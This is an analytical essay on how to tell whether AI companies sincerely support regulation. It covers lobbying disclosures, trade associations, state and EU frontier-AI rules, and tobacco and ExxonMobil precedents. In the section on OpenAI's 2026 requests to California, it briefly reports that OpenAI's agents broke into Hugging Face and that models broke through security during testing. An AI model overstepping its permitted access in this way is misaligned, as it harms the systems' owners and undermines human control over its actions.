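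Combined lobbying totals for several companies can vary with how the spending is counted. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the three companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definitions, which the other two did not use. Adding payments to outside firms to a company's own total also counts that money twice, because the total already includes it.

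None of these numbers helps show whether a company sincerely wants DNA screening. The count of lobbyists includes people on every side of every AI bill. The spending grew for reasons unrelated to biology. In early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, and its filing listed defense procurement and supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on the company. A company would have spent more in such a year whether its support for screening was sincere or strategic.

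*OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, notes that a subject's appearance in a lobbying filing does not reveal support or opposition, so readers have to check public positions and other documents. The filings therefore can't support the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." POGO itself notes that some AI companies favor more oversight.

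### Records that show a side

Some American states, unlike the federal government, require lobbyists to report their clients' positions on bills. In Iowa, lobbyists declare whether their client is for a bill, against it or undecided. In Colorado, they report whether they are supporting, opposing, trying to amend or only monitoring a bill. An analyst can check directly whether these entries match a company's press releases. State records don't help, though, with a policy that only Congress is considering.

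California's lobbying reports list bills but not the positions companies took on them. Legislative staff analyses, written before a committee votes, partly fill this gap. They usually end with a list of the organizations that have registered support or opposition, drawn largely from letters to the committee. A company that praised DNA screening in Washington could be listed as supporting or opposing a California bill on gene synthesis, or not be listed at all. A missing name is harder to interpret than registered opposition, because companies don't register support for many bills they like.

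The European Union's Transparency Register covers lobbying of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Registered organizations list the EU laws they follow, the associations they belong to and a range for their annual lobbying spending. The Commission separately publishes lists of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Like the LD-2, the register can show that a company took an interest in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, but not what the company asked for.

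Regulatory comments do show what a company asked for. In an October 2025 comment to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) urged the federal government to "unlock more energy by removing or modernizing regulations." The company's LD-2 for the same quarter has only the words "cloud computing and infrastructure." The comment plausibly indicates what OpenAI sought in at least some of that lobbying, though its lobbyists may have been pursuing something else under the same heading. However, companies write most comments expecting journalists and competitors to read them. Papers that officials release under freedom of information laws are better evidence of what a company says when it expects fewer readers. Congress is exempt from the federal law, so requests under it can reveal a company's communications with agencies but not its talks with members of Congress.

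Researchers have built datasets from several of these sources. *Polarized Pluralism* (2020), by the political scientists Jesse Crosson, Alexander Furnas and Geoffrey Lorenz, combined interest groups' public positions on bills in Congress with lawmakers' votes on the same bills to place more than 2,600 groups on a single ideological scale. It found little conservative skew until it weighted the groups by campaign donations and lobbying spending. CHORUS, a dataset from Galen Hall and colleagues, collects millions of positions that groups took on bills in 17 state legislatures. Both datasets record declared positions, which an LD-2 doesn't. But a declared position can be strategic, so these datasets can reveal a contradiction between two statements without showing which one is sincere.

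*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on 40 federal requests about AI. Removing very short comments, duplicates and mass mailings reduced the sample from 13,698 to 2,664. A language model extracted every source the comments cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This challenges the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical material, at least through comments. The study can't show whether anyone's position was sincere, because its data cover the evidence people cited and not what they wanted.

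Researchers at Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon built another dataset from 100 news stories about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations over the AI Act. They found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Companies often claimed, for example, that regulation stifles innovation. Reporters write about lobbying that looks suspicious, and rarely about a company whose private letters matched its speeches, so the dataset can show that a tactic exists but is a poor guide to how often companies use it.

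### OpenAI and the AI Act

The best-known case of an AI company's private documents complicating its public position concerns the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate the AI industry and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Over the following weeks he met heads of government and repeated that the technology needed rules.

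On June 20, 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. Through freedom of information requests to the European Commission, he had obtained documents including a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. Lawmakers were then considering whether to class general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have put heavier duties on them. OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," adding that people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. It also objected to an amendment that would have covered systems producing text or images that people might mistake for human work, and argued that the Act's labeling requirements were enough. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it set lighter duties for "foundation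 models," the large models on which developers build other products.

OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft Act as it then stood. It said the Act had changed a great deal since then, that it had spoken publicly about the technology's growing capabilities, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It also told *Time* that it had supported the separate category for foundation models.

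Some of this reply holds up. The paper came eight months before Altman's testimony, and before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show that he was saying one thing in Washington while his staff said the opposite in Brussels. The paper and the testimony also addressed different subjects. A company can want licenses for powerful future models and still think GPT-3 doesn't belong in the same class as software that screens job applicants. OpenAI didn't hide its discomfort with the Act, either. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

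The reply does not address another criticism. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told *Time* that OpenAI boasted of its safety practices but resisted when lawmakers proposed making such practices a legal minimum. By that account, the company supported regulation in general but resisted the binding rule under consideration. A sincere supporter of regulation who disliked the draft could take that position, as could a company that wanted credit for its speeches without taking on any duties. A binding alternative in the company's private papers, such as "drop this clause and enact that one," would distinguish the two. Pointing to labeling rules already in the bill is a weak form of such an alternative.

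If a company tells legislators to require screening of DNA synthesis orders rather than regulate AI models, its comments to health agencies on how strict the screening should be are better evidence of whether it is sincere than its speeches.

### Trade associations

A company can also oppose a policy it publicly supports by paying a trade association that lobbies against it. Associations lobby in their own name and need not list their members in their letters. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, whose lobbyists approached the White House in 2025, as Tanglis and O'Grady note. The coalition's spending more than tripled in a year, to $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026. The members' interests plainly coincide with the association's in this case, so there is no contradiction. There would be one if an association fought a safety bill while its members praised the bill's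 aims.

When a trade association lobbies against a member company's public position, the company usually responds that it does not control the association. This is often true, because large associations take positions on hundreds of subjects, and a company may join for tax policy and dislike the rest. Swenson made a similar point about Medicare when he warned that the National Association of Manufacturers represented only part of industry.

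Filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act can help show whether a company took an active part in its trade association's lobbying. U.S. House of Representatives guidance separates passive members, who pay dues, attend general meetings and answer questionnaires, from active ones, who help choose lobbyists, set priorities among bills or sit on a committee responsible for lobbying. An organization that gives more than $5,000 a quarter toward someone else's lobbying and takes an active part in it generally counts as an affiliated organization, which the filing must name. But if the association lists the company as a member on its public website, the filing can omit the company unless the company controls the lobbying "in whole or major part," which the guidance sets at roughly 20 percent. Analysts therefore need to check committee rosters and board lists as well as filings.

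Companies that disagree with an association they belong to can show it publicly. In 2009, Apple resigned from the US Chamber of Commerce over its fight against federal climate rules. Nike gave up its board seat but remained a member, saying it would argue for climate legislation from the inside. Apple's resignation is stronger evidence of disagreement because the company gave up all the benefits of membership. Nike's choice is harder to weigh because outsiders can't observe how hard a company argues inside a committee. A member that takes neither step, and doesn't write its own letter to the lawmakers who received the association's, has let the association's position stand as its own. I would still count that as weaker evidence than a letter from the company itself opposing the policy.

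### Coding the record

Analysts who already distrust or favor a company can usually find a document or speech that supports their view, so they should decide what to look for before reading its public statements and lobbying records.

The analyst first states the company's claim in a single sentence with a date range, such as "between January 2025 and September 2026, the company said that federal law should require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers." A vaguer sentence, such as "the company supports biosecurity," would fit almost any lobbying record. Next, the analyst lists every instrument that would put the policy into effect, including bills in Congress, state bills, agency rules and requests for comment. It helps to finish this list before reading any of the company's records, because the analyst will otherwise tend to choose instruments that make the company look good or bad.

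Each record on each instrument then gets one of four codes:

- **Support** means the company asked for the instrument to pass or take effect.
- **Oppose** means it asked for the instrument to fail, or to become voluntary when the claim was that it should be mandatory.
- **Amend** means it accepted the instrument on condition of changes. A note should say whether the changes would strengthen or weaken the duty, because a request to cover benchtop DNA printers and a request to exempt most suppliers are both amendments.
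- **Silent** means the company took no recorded side. An LD-2 that names the bill belongs here, with a note that lobbying took place.

The record test compares public statements, private submissions and association letters, each recorded in its own column. Two people should code the records independently and compare results. Tran and colleagues had four annotators do this on 153 passages before relying on a model for the rest. The annotators agreed well, but not perfectly, on where each citation began and ended.

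Silence should be counted separately because leaving it out distorts the result. Suppose a company supported three of ten instruments, sought amendments to one and said nothing about the other six. It supported 75 percent of the instruments on which it took a side, but only 30 percent of all ten. Quoting only the higher figure overstates the company's support, while counting the six silences as opposition would be unfair if, for example, the company had two lobbyists to follow a hundred bills.

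A company's silence on a bill is stronger evidence when its lobbying reports are usually detailed. Suppose a company names specific bills in its LD-2s, and that a sincere supporter of a screening bill would leave it out 50 percent of the time and a strategic supporter 80 percent of the time. An observer who started out thinking the company was as likely to be sincere as strategic should then put the chance of sincerity at about 38 percent. If the company writes only "artificial intelligence" in every report, those rates might be 95 and 98 percent, and the observer should only drop to about 49 percent. (These percentages are invented, like the earlier ones.) A company that files vague reports therefore loses little credibility by its silence, but it also gives up the chance to use those reports in its own defense.

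## Comparing a company's positions across jurisdictions

Lobbying filings rarely show which side a company took. But the largest AI companies deal with many governments, and in 2025 and 2026 several of those governments adopted similar rules for the most capable AI models. An analyst can now compare a company's positions on those rules across jurisdictions.

Comparing positions across jurisdictions works best when a company gives a general reason for its position. A company that says publishing its safety plans would help terrorists should oppose a publication requirement everywhere, because by its reasoning the plans would help terrorists no matter which legislature required them. If it accepts the requirement in one place and fights it in another, the reason it gave can't be the whole explanation. A local reason, such as a complaint that one state's agency has too few experts, doesn't commit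 the company to anything elsewhere.

The materials-first claim applies equally in every state, because the biology is the same. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, sets reporting standards for the possibility that a model could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A company that supports this law contradicts itself if it tells another legislature that rules on AI models are the wrong way to prevent the same weapons, though it can consistently ask for DNA screening as well.

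### Building a matched comparison

A comparison should use rules that impose the same duty, and two AI laws may impose different ones. Colorado's AI Act covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, while the California, New York and Illinois laws cover catastrophic risks from the largest models, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains. A company can therefore support California's law and oppose Colorado's without contradicting itself.

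The rules should also have the same thresholds, since these determine which companies must comply. The Illinois law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same two figures. If Illinois had set the revenue line at $5 million, a large developer might have supported California's law and opposed Illinois's because it worried about start-ups that build on its models.

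The statements being compared should date from the same few months, because new evidence or a new political threat can change a company's position everywhere at once.

Enforcement provisions will rarely match exactly, so the analyst should note the differences. Under the Illinois bill, only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation, and lawmakers amended the bill to state that it gives private citizens no right to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. A company could reasonably accept that bill and oppose one that imposes identical duties but lets anyone sue.

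State laws in California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the laws differ on audits. California requires no independent audit of whether a developer follows its framework. WTOP News reports that New York's RAISE Act requires one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it, and that Illinois requires one every year. A company that objects to audits could therefore support California's law and oppose Illinois's.

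The European Union's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is harder to compare with a state law. The code is voluntary and describes how developers can meet duties that the AI Act already imposes. Signing shows that a company prefers this way of complying to finding its own, so a company that wishes the AI Act had never passed could still sign. A company's position on a state bill that hasn't passed is better evidence of whether it wants regulation, because the bill could still fail.

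### Five companies and four rules

| Company | EU code (2025) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Asked for other ways to comply while the bill was pending; later said it had supported the law | Says it supported the law | Supported |
| Anthropic | Signed | Endorsed while the bill was pending | Not established | Supported |
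| Google | Signed | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft | Signed | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Refused to sign | Not established | Not established | Not established |

"Not established" means it is unknown whether the company took a position. It may have done so in a committee letter or a press statement, so these entries don't show that it stayed silent.

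Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act itself. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the last of these. Meta could have done the same, so a dislike of the copyright chapter doesn't fully explain its refusal. Kaplan's objection that the code exceeded the Act applies only to Europe, so it doesn't commit Meta to a position on the American laws.

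The best-matched pair of OpenAI positions dates from the summer of 2025, when companies were signing the EU code and the California legislature was considering SB 53. On August 11, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had therefore compared the two sets of rules itself. Lehane asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

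A developer that signed the EU code would have taken on duties much like California's, so accepting its signature would have saved paperwork without lowering the standard much. A developer with only a federal agreement would have promised less. OpenAI's agreement was to work with the government on evaluating its models' national security capabilities, and nothing in the letter would have required a developer with such an agreement to publish a safety framework. The Substack writer nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the proposal regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing the regulator that requires the least. That criticism fits the federal option better than the European one.

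OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported. The August 2025 letter doesn't name the bill, and its request would have given developers a way around the state's duties. The entry for that month in the record test should be "amend," with a note that the requested change would have weakened the duty. By June 2026 OpenAI (2026) was naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as models for other states, which is real support, although the first two were already law.

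Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, while the trade groups CTA and Chamber of Progress were lobbying against it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state rules, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington." Within a month, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told California that they preferred consistent rules, but only Anthropic had asked for the bill to pass. So a preference for national rules can't by itself explain why a company withholds support from a state bill.

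### One national rule or a patchwork

Companies that resist a state bill often say that they want one national rule instead of fifty. The argument has merit, because each law can bring its own forms, deadlines, definitions and auditors, which a small company may struggle to track. Laws can also conflict, for example if one state requires a company to publish something that another requires it to keep secret. In January 2026 a group of organizations asked Congress to suspend some state AI laws while it worked on a national framework. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) describes preemption as a familiar way to give an industry one predictable standard.

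The burden is easy to overstate for the laws in the table. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork drawn from the 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) counted 1,109 AI-related bills that year, but the ones California enacted alongside SB 53 dealt with subjects such as pricing software, sexual deepfakes and police reports. Few of the 1,109 bills would have imposed a second set of catastrophic-risk duties on OpenAI.

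The three laws that do impose such duties differ but do not conflict. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. In California and Illinois, the deadline is 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer can meet all three states' deadlines by reporting to each state by the earliest one that applies. It still has to file three reports, but that is a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

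The larger problem with the patchwork argument is that it leaves out how strict the national rule should be. Let P stand for a patchwork of state laws on AI models, F for a single federal law on them, and N, as before, for no new rule. A company that complains about the patchwork is claiming that

U(F) > U(P).

A lawmaker who wants to know whether the company sincerely supports a federal law needs to know whether

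U(F) > U(N).

A company can truthfully complain about the patchwork of state laws and prefer a single federal standard to it, but still want most of all for Congress to block the state laws without replacing them.

A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The provision would have ended the patchwork of state laws without putting any new duties on developers, so lobbying for it would have shown only that a company disliked those laws.

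A company's claim that it opposes state AI laws to avoid a patchwork of rules is more believable if it backs a specific federal rule about as strong as the state laws it wants to replace, and more believable still if it accepts those laws until the federal rule takes effect. A general call for national standards is weak evidence when Congress is unlikely to pass any, because the company can make the call with little risk of having to comply.

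### The federal draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which gave companies a specific federal proposal to respond to. The draft would require transparency and third-party audits and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted state laws so broadly. A company that wanted a national rule about as strong as the state laws had good reason to support the draft or say what it would change.

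The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, was friendlier but did not endorse it. TechNet's statement said the draft should advance a long-overdue conversation about national rules and help avoid a patchwork. Two weeks earlier, a TechNet representative had told Illinois lawmakers that SB 315's audits would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

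TechNet's two statements are consistent if it expected the federal law to provide the missing standards. But a group that prefers to discuss audits in Congress, where the proposal was further from becoming law, would probably make the same statements. If TechNet said it would accept mandatory audits once national standards exist, that would help distinguish the two explanations.

Anthropic's position is the easier one to read, because it clearly opposes preemption without a federal standard. On June 10 it asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the company's condition that the federal law be at least as strong as its own proposal, which includes independent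 evaluation of models. Even then, Anthropic (2026) wrote, preemption should cover only the specific functions that Congress takes over, and complying with federal law should not protect a company from liability under state law. Requiring a law as strong as its own proposal also lets Anthropic oppose almost any bill that Congress could realistically pass, so an analyst should watch whether it names one that it would accept.

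OpenAI's position changed during 2026. In April it was "actively pushing" to prevent states from passing their own AI laws, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). On June 2, two days before the Obernolte-Trahan draft came out, it published a blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposed annual independent audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and enforceable penalties. The blueprint also proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release once it has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks once the whole framework was in place.

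The blueprint matches Illinois, the strictest of the three states, on audits, and its mandatory federal testing goes beyond anything in the state laws. It is therefore better evidence for the patchwork explanation than the 2025 letter, which would have let a voluntary agreement replace state law. But OpenAI wrote the blueprint, and companies find it easier to support their own proposals than a bill that someone else might amend. In a July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said only that many provisions of the Obernolte-Trahan draft were thoughtful and worthy of support. The post also warned states against taking on national security decisions or highly technical reviews that federal experts could handle better.

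On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted common rules for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear incident reporting, national preparedness and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development. The rules would apply only to the few companies building the most capable systems, and would not restrict open models as such. OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar," but the post endorsed no federal bill, although the Obernolte-Trahan draft had been public for three months.

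OpenAI was more specific about the states. It promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted, and endorsed four California bills, including one on DNA synthesis screening. Another, SB 813, creates a process for approving organizations to assess AI risks. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would rather have such assessments at the federal level but that California could help in the meantime. A company that used the patchwork argument only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to say this. But OpenAI endorsed the bills only after all four had passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them, including SB 813, the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had earlier lobbied against some of the four.

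*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes OpenAI's request in August that California add rules to SB 53. OpenAI asked that companies have to notify an organization promptly if their models break through its security during testing and access or damage its systems. This request is somewhat stronger evidence of sincerity because the new duty would apply to OpenAI itself. But OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so the company also had a reputation to repair.

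Google, Microsoft and Meta's stances on preemption without a federal standard are not established.

### Innocent reasons for inconsistency

A company can take different positions on matching rules without hiding anything, because its offices in Brussels and Sacramento may have different managers and lawyers and be unaware of each other's statements. An analyst can check this by looking at who signed the documents. Poor coordination between offices doesn't explain OpenAI's position in 2025, because Lehane's letter to Newsom discussed the European and Californian rules together. He also signed the September 2026 announcement, so separate departments don't explain the change in position between the two documents.

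Legal differences can also explain much of the variation in a company's positions. A voluntary code and a statute with penalties create different risks, even if the company would produce the same document under both. Courts in different places may interpret the same vague phrase differently. A company that objects to a specific legal difference should be willing to support the bill once lawmakers remove it. In Illinois, amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information, according to CBS News. Anthropic backed the bill throughout and sent representatives to the signing.

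Companies can also learn from an earlier law or bill. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, because its precise testing requirements might quickly become outdated. He thought SB 53 struck a better balance. That explanation is plausible because the two bills did differ in the way he described. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. This is also plausible but harder to separate from politics. OpenAI changed its position when lawmakers were paying more attention to AI safety. In March 2025, with a new administration opposed to strict rules, Axios (2025) had described top AI companies moving away from calls for regulation.

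Innocent reasons are common enough that a single mismatch shouldn't count for too much. Suppose 20 percent of sincere companies would take different positions on a matched pair of rules, and 50 percent of strategic companies would. An observer who started at even odds and found a mismatch should put the chance that the company is sincere at about 29 percent. Matching positions should raise the figure to about 62 percent. (These percentages are invented too.)

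Several mismatches in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. Separate offices and legal quirks should sometimes make a company friendlier to the bill closer to passing and sometimes to the one further from passing. They are a poor explanation if the company always prefers the bill further from passing. A company equally likely to favor either bill would do that across five independent pairs only about 3 percent of the time. The true figure would be higher because real pairs are rarely independent. For example, the same lobbyist may have written all five letters.

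## Whether a company will pay for the alternative it recommends

A company that takes the same position in every legislature is consistent, but it may have given up nothing to do so. An AI developer can praise DNA synthesis screening in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels for a few hours of staff time, and DNA suppliers will bear most of the cost if lawmakers take the advice. An analyst using the acceptance test looks at what the company has given up for the alternative it recommends.

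### When a cost tells companies apart

In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can reveal what words can't. Employers can't directly see how able a job applicant is. But if studying is easier for able people, a degree can identify them even if the course taught them nothing useful, because other applicants would find the degree too hard to be worth getting. Economists call such an action a costly signal. Publicly endorsing screening is a poor signal because a company that wants no rule at all can do it as easily as one that wants the mandate.

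The cost also has to fall within a certain range. Suppose again that a company spends c on lobbying for a screening mandate, which raises the mandate's chance of passing by Δp. Let B stand for what any developer gains from the spending, whether or not it wants screening, such as goodwill and a lower chance of model rules. A company should spend the money when

c < B + Δp × (U(S) − U(N)).

The last term is positive for a sincere company and negative for a strategic one. Suppose B is $2 million and Δp is five percentage points. A sincere company that values the mandate at $40 million should pay up to $4 million, while a strategic company that would lose $10 million from the mandate should pay up to $1.5 million. Both will sign a letter that costs $20,000, but only the sincere company will pay for a $3 million campaign. Neither will pay $5 million, so refusing a very high price doesn't show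 bad faith.

A serious threat of model rules raises the whole range. If B rises to $20 million, the strategic company should be willing to pay up to $19.5 million, and an analyst can no longer use the $3 million campaign to distinguish the two companies. So while a model bill is advancing, an analyst should compare a developer's spending on screening with what the bill would cost it, rather than with its usual lobbying budget.

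### A ladder of support

A company's support for a policy can range from a sentence in a speech to backing a legal duty on itself. At each level, an analyst should ask who would bear the burden, whether the company's alternative could pass and whether it would work.

| Form of support | Who bears the cost? | Could the alternative pass? | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention in a speech or comment | Almost nobody | Usually there is no measure to judge | Too vague to judge |
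| Joint letter | The signers, who share a small risk of annoying allies | Check whether the letter names a measure or only a goal | Signers often settle on general wording |
| Named bill | The company, which finds it harder to object to the text later | Check sponsors, hearings and vote counts | Anyone can read the text |
| Own lobbying money | The company, unless the same lobbyists are fighting model rules | Check whether the lobbyists met undecided lawmakers | Check whether they asked for a stronger or a weaker text |
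| Funding for delivery | The company, less any goodwill it buys | It needs no vote, but opponents of a law can cite it as a reason not to hold one | Check whether outsiders measure the results |
| Duty on the company itself | The company, unless its rivals suffer more | Check whether support lasts as the bill advances | Check whether the duty covers the conduct that creates the risk |

OpenAI's early contacts with the European Commission were near the bottom of this scale, because lawmakers can't hold a company to an alternative it hasn't described. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a June 2022 meeting at which the company's staff worried that officials would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source recalled that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." The company sent its written proposals three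 months later.

A signature on a joint letter, such as the one from AI company chiefs on DNA screening, is slightly better evidence of sincerity than an unsigned statement because it attaches a person's name to a request. Endorsing a specific bill is stronger evidence, since opponents can quote the endorsement if the company later tries to weaken the text.

The order is only approximate. A donation to a screening program could cost less than a month of serious lobbying, and a company can accept a duty that it already meets. Spending that ranks high can also do very little for the stated goal, as tobacco companies showed for decades.

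### Paying for programs that do not work

Tobacco companies began funding programs against youth smoking in the 1980s. In the late 1990s, Philip Morris and two competitors began offering smokers limited help with quitting, such as website links to government resources. The spending on youth programs does not by itself show that the companies wanted fewer young people to smoke.

*It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a case study of Philip Morris's work on quitting, summarizes earlier research that found the companies had not intended the youth programs to reduce youth smoking. The programs improved the industry's image, won it allies among policymakers and regulators, helped it forestall tobacco control laws, and gave it something to cite in court. They also diverted money from programs that worked, such as those that confronted the industry directly, to programs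 that could include the companies as partners.

Where a company runs a program can show what the program is for. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the tobacco industry promoted one campaign as a way to help parents keep their children from smoking, and introduced it in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people. Doctors and legislators endorsed the campaign, but the industry never meant it to reach parents. It used the campaign to persuade politicians that they didn't need to regulate tobacco marketing. A company that wanted to prevent smoking would have had more reason to start where the most teenagers smoked.

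Some of the tobacco industry's measures did restrict its own business. *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities* lists several at Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, including age checks in shops, an end to free samples in the United States and an end to vending machine sales. Altria also gave grants to youth organizations. But it stopped paying for product placement because of the Master Settlement Agreement, the 1998 deal between tobacco companies and state governments. An analyst shouldn't credit a company for obeying an agreement that settled lawsuits against it.

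Tobacco companies' prevention programs are an imperfect comparison for DNA screening because a tobacco company loses future customers if prevention succeeds, while an AI developer loses almost nothing if screening succeeds. Developers therefore have little reason to sabotage screening. Some may not care whether it works, though, because a weak screening mandate can distract lawmakers from rules on AI models about as well as a strong one.

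The contents of a developer's proposal matter more than the amount of money behind it. If the developer backs DNA screening that leaves out benchtop printers or lets suppliers skip checks on customers, someone planning an attack could still use those routes. It also matters who controls the evaluation. A developer might pay an independent laboratory to place disguised test orders with DNA suppliers and publish how many get through. Unlike the tobacco industry's partnerships, such a program could embarrass its sponsor.

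### Supporting a policy that cannot pass

A company can safely endorse an effective policy if Congress is never going to enact it. ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax is the best-known example, because one of its lobbyists was secretly recorded discussing it.

Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, publicly backed a carbon tax in January 2009, shortly before Barack Obama took office. Obama planned a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook* recounts how Tillerson presented the tax as the alternative. By 2013 cap and trade had failed in Congress, and Tillerson said he "would not support putting a carbon tax in place today," because he expected gains from technology and less intrusive policies. The company later returned to supporting a tax.

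In May 2021, reporters from Unearthed, part of the environmental group Greenpeace, posed as recruiters and interviewed Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist, over Zoom. He told them that "nobody is going to propose a tax on all Americans" and that the company knew this. He said that supporting a carbon tax gave ExxonMobil "a talking point" because the company could then say what it was for. When the reporter asked whether the company had calculated that the tax would never happen, McCoy agreed.

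Endorsing a policy that has almost no chance of passing costs a company little, even if the policy itself would be expensive. If, hypothetically, a carbon tax would cost a company $2 billion and its endorsement raises the chance of a tax by one in a million, the expected cost of endorsing it is $2,000. The endorsement also lets the company answer lawmakers who accuse it of opposing everything.

ExxonMobil replied that the allegations contained "important factual misstatements" at odds with its "firm commitment to carbon pricing." It said the two lobbyists in the investigation had not helped to develop its policy positions. The company acknowledged that a tax lacked broad support and said it was discussing other ways to put a uniform, predictable cost on carbon. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it also apologized for the remarks.

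Both the recording and the company's reply have weaknesses as evidence. Lobbyists boast to recruiters, and McCoy was guessing at other people's motives when he spoke of the "cynical side" of himself. But he spoke for the company to senators, so he knew how it used the position even if others had written it. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2021) wrote to McCoy in July that he had described the company's support for a carbon price as a mere publicity stunt. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked Greenpeace in August for the full, unedited video and a transcript, so that people could judge his answers in context.

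Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) noted that McCoy had also said ExxonMobil wanted to work with lawmakers on a carbon tax and would support a bill if somebody put one forward. McCoy thought nobody would, so the promise committed the company to very little and is weak evidence of sincerity. A better check is whether any member of Congress had introduced a carbon tax bill at the time and whether ExxonMobil had endorsed it by name.

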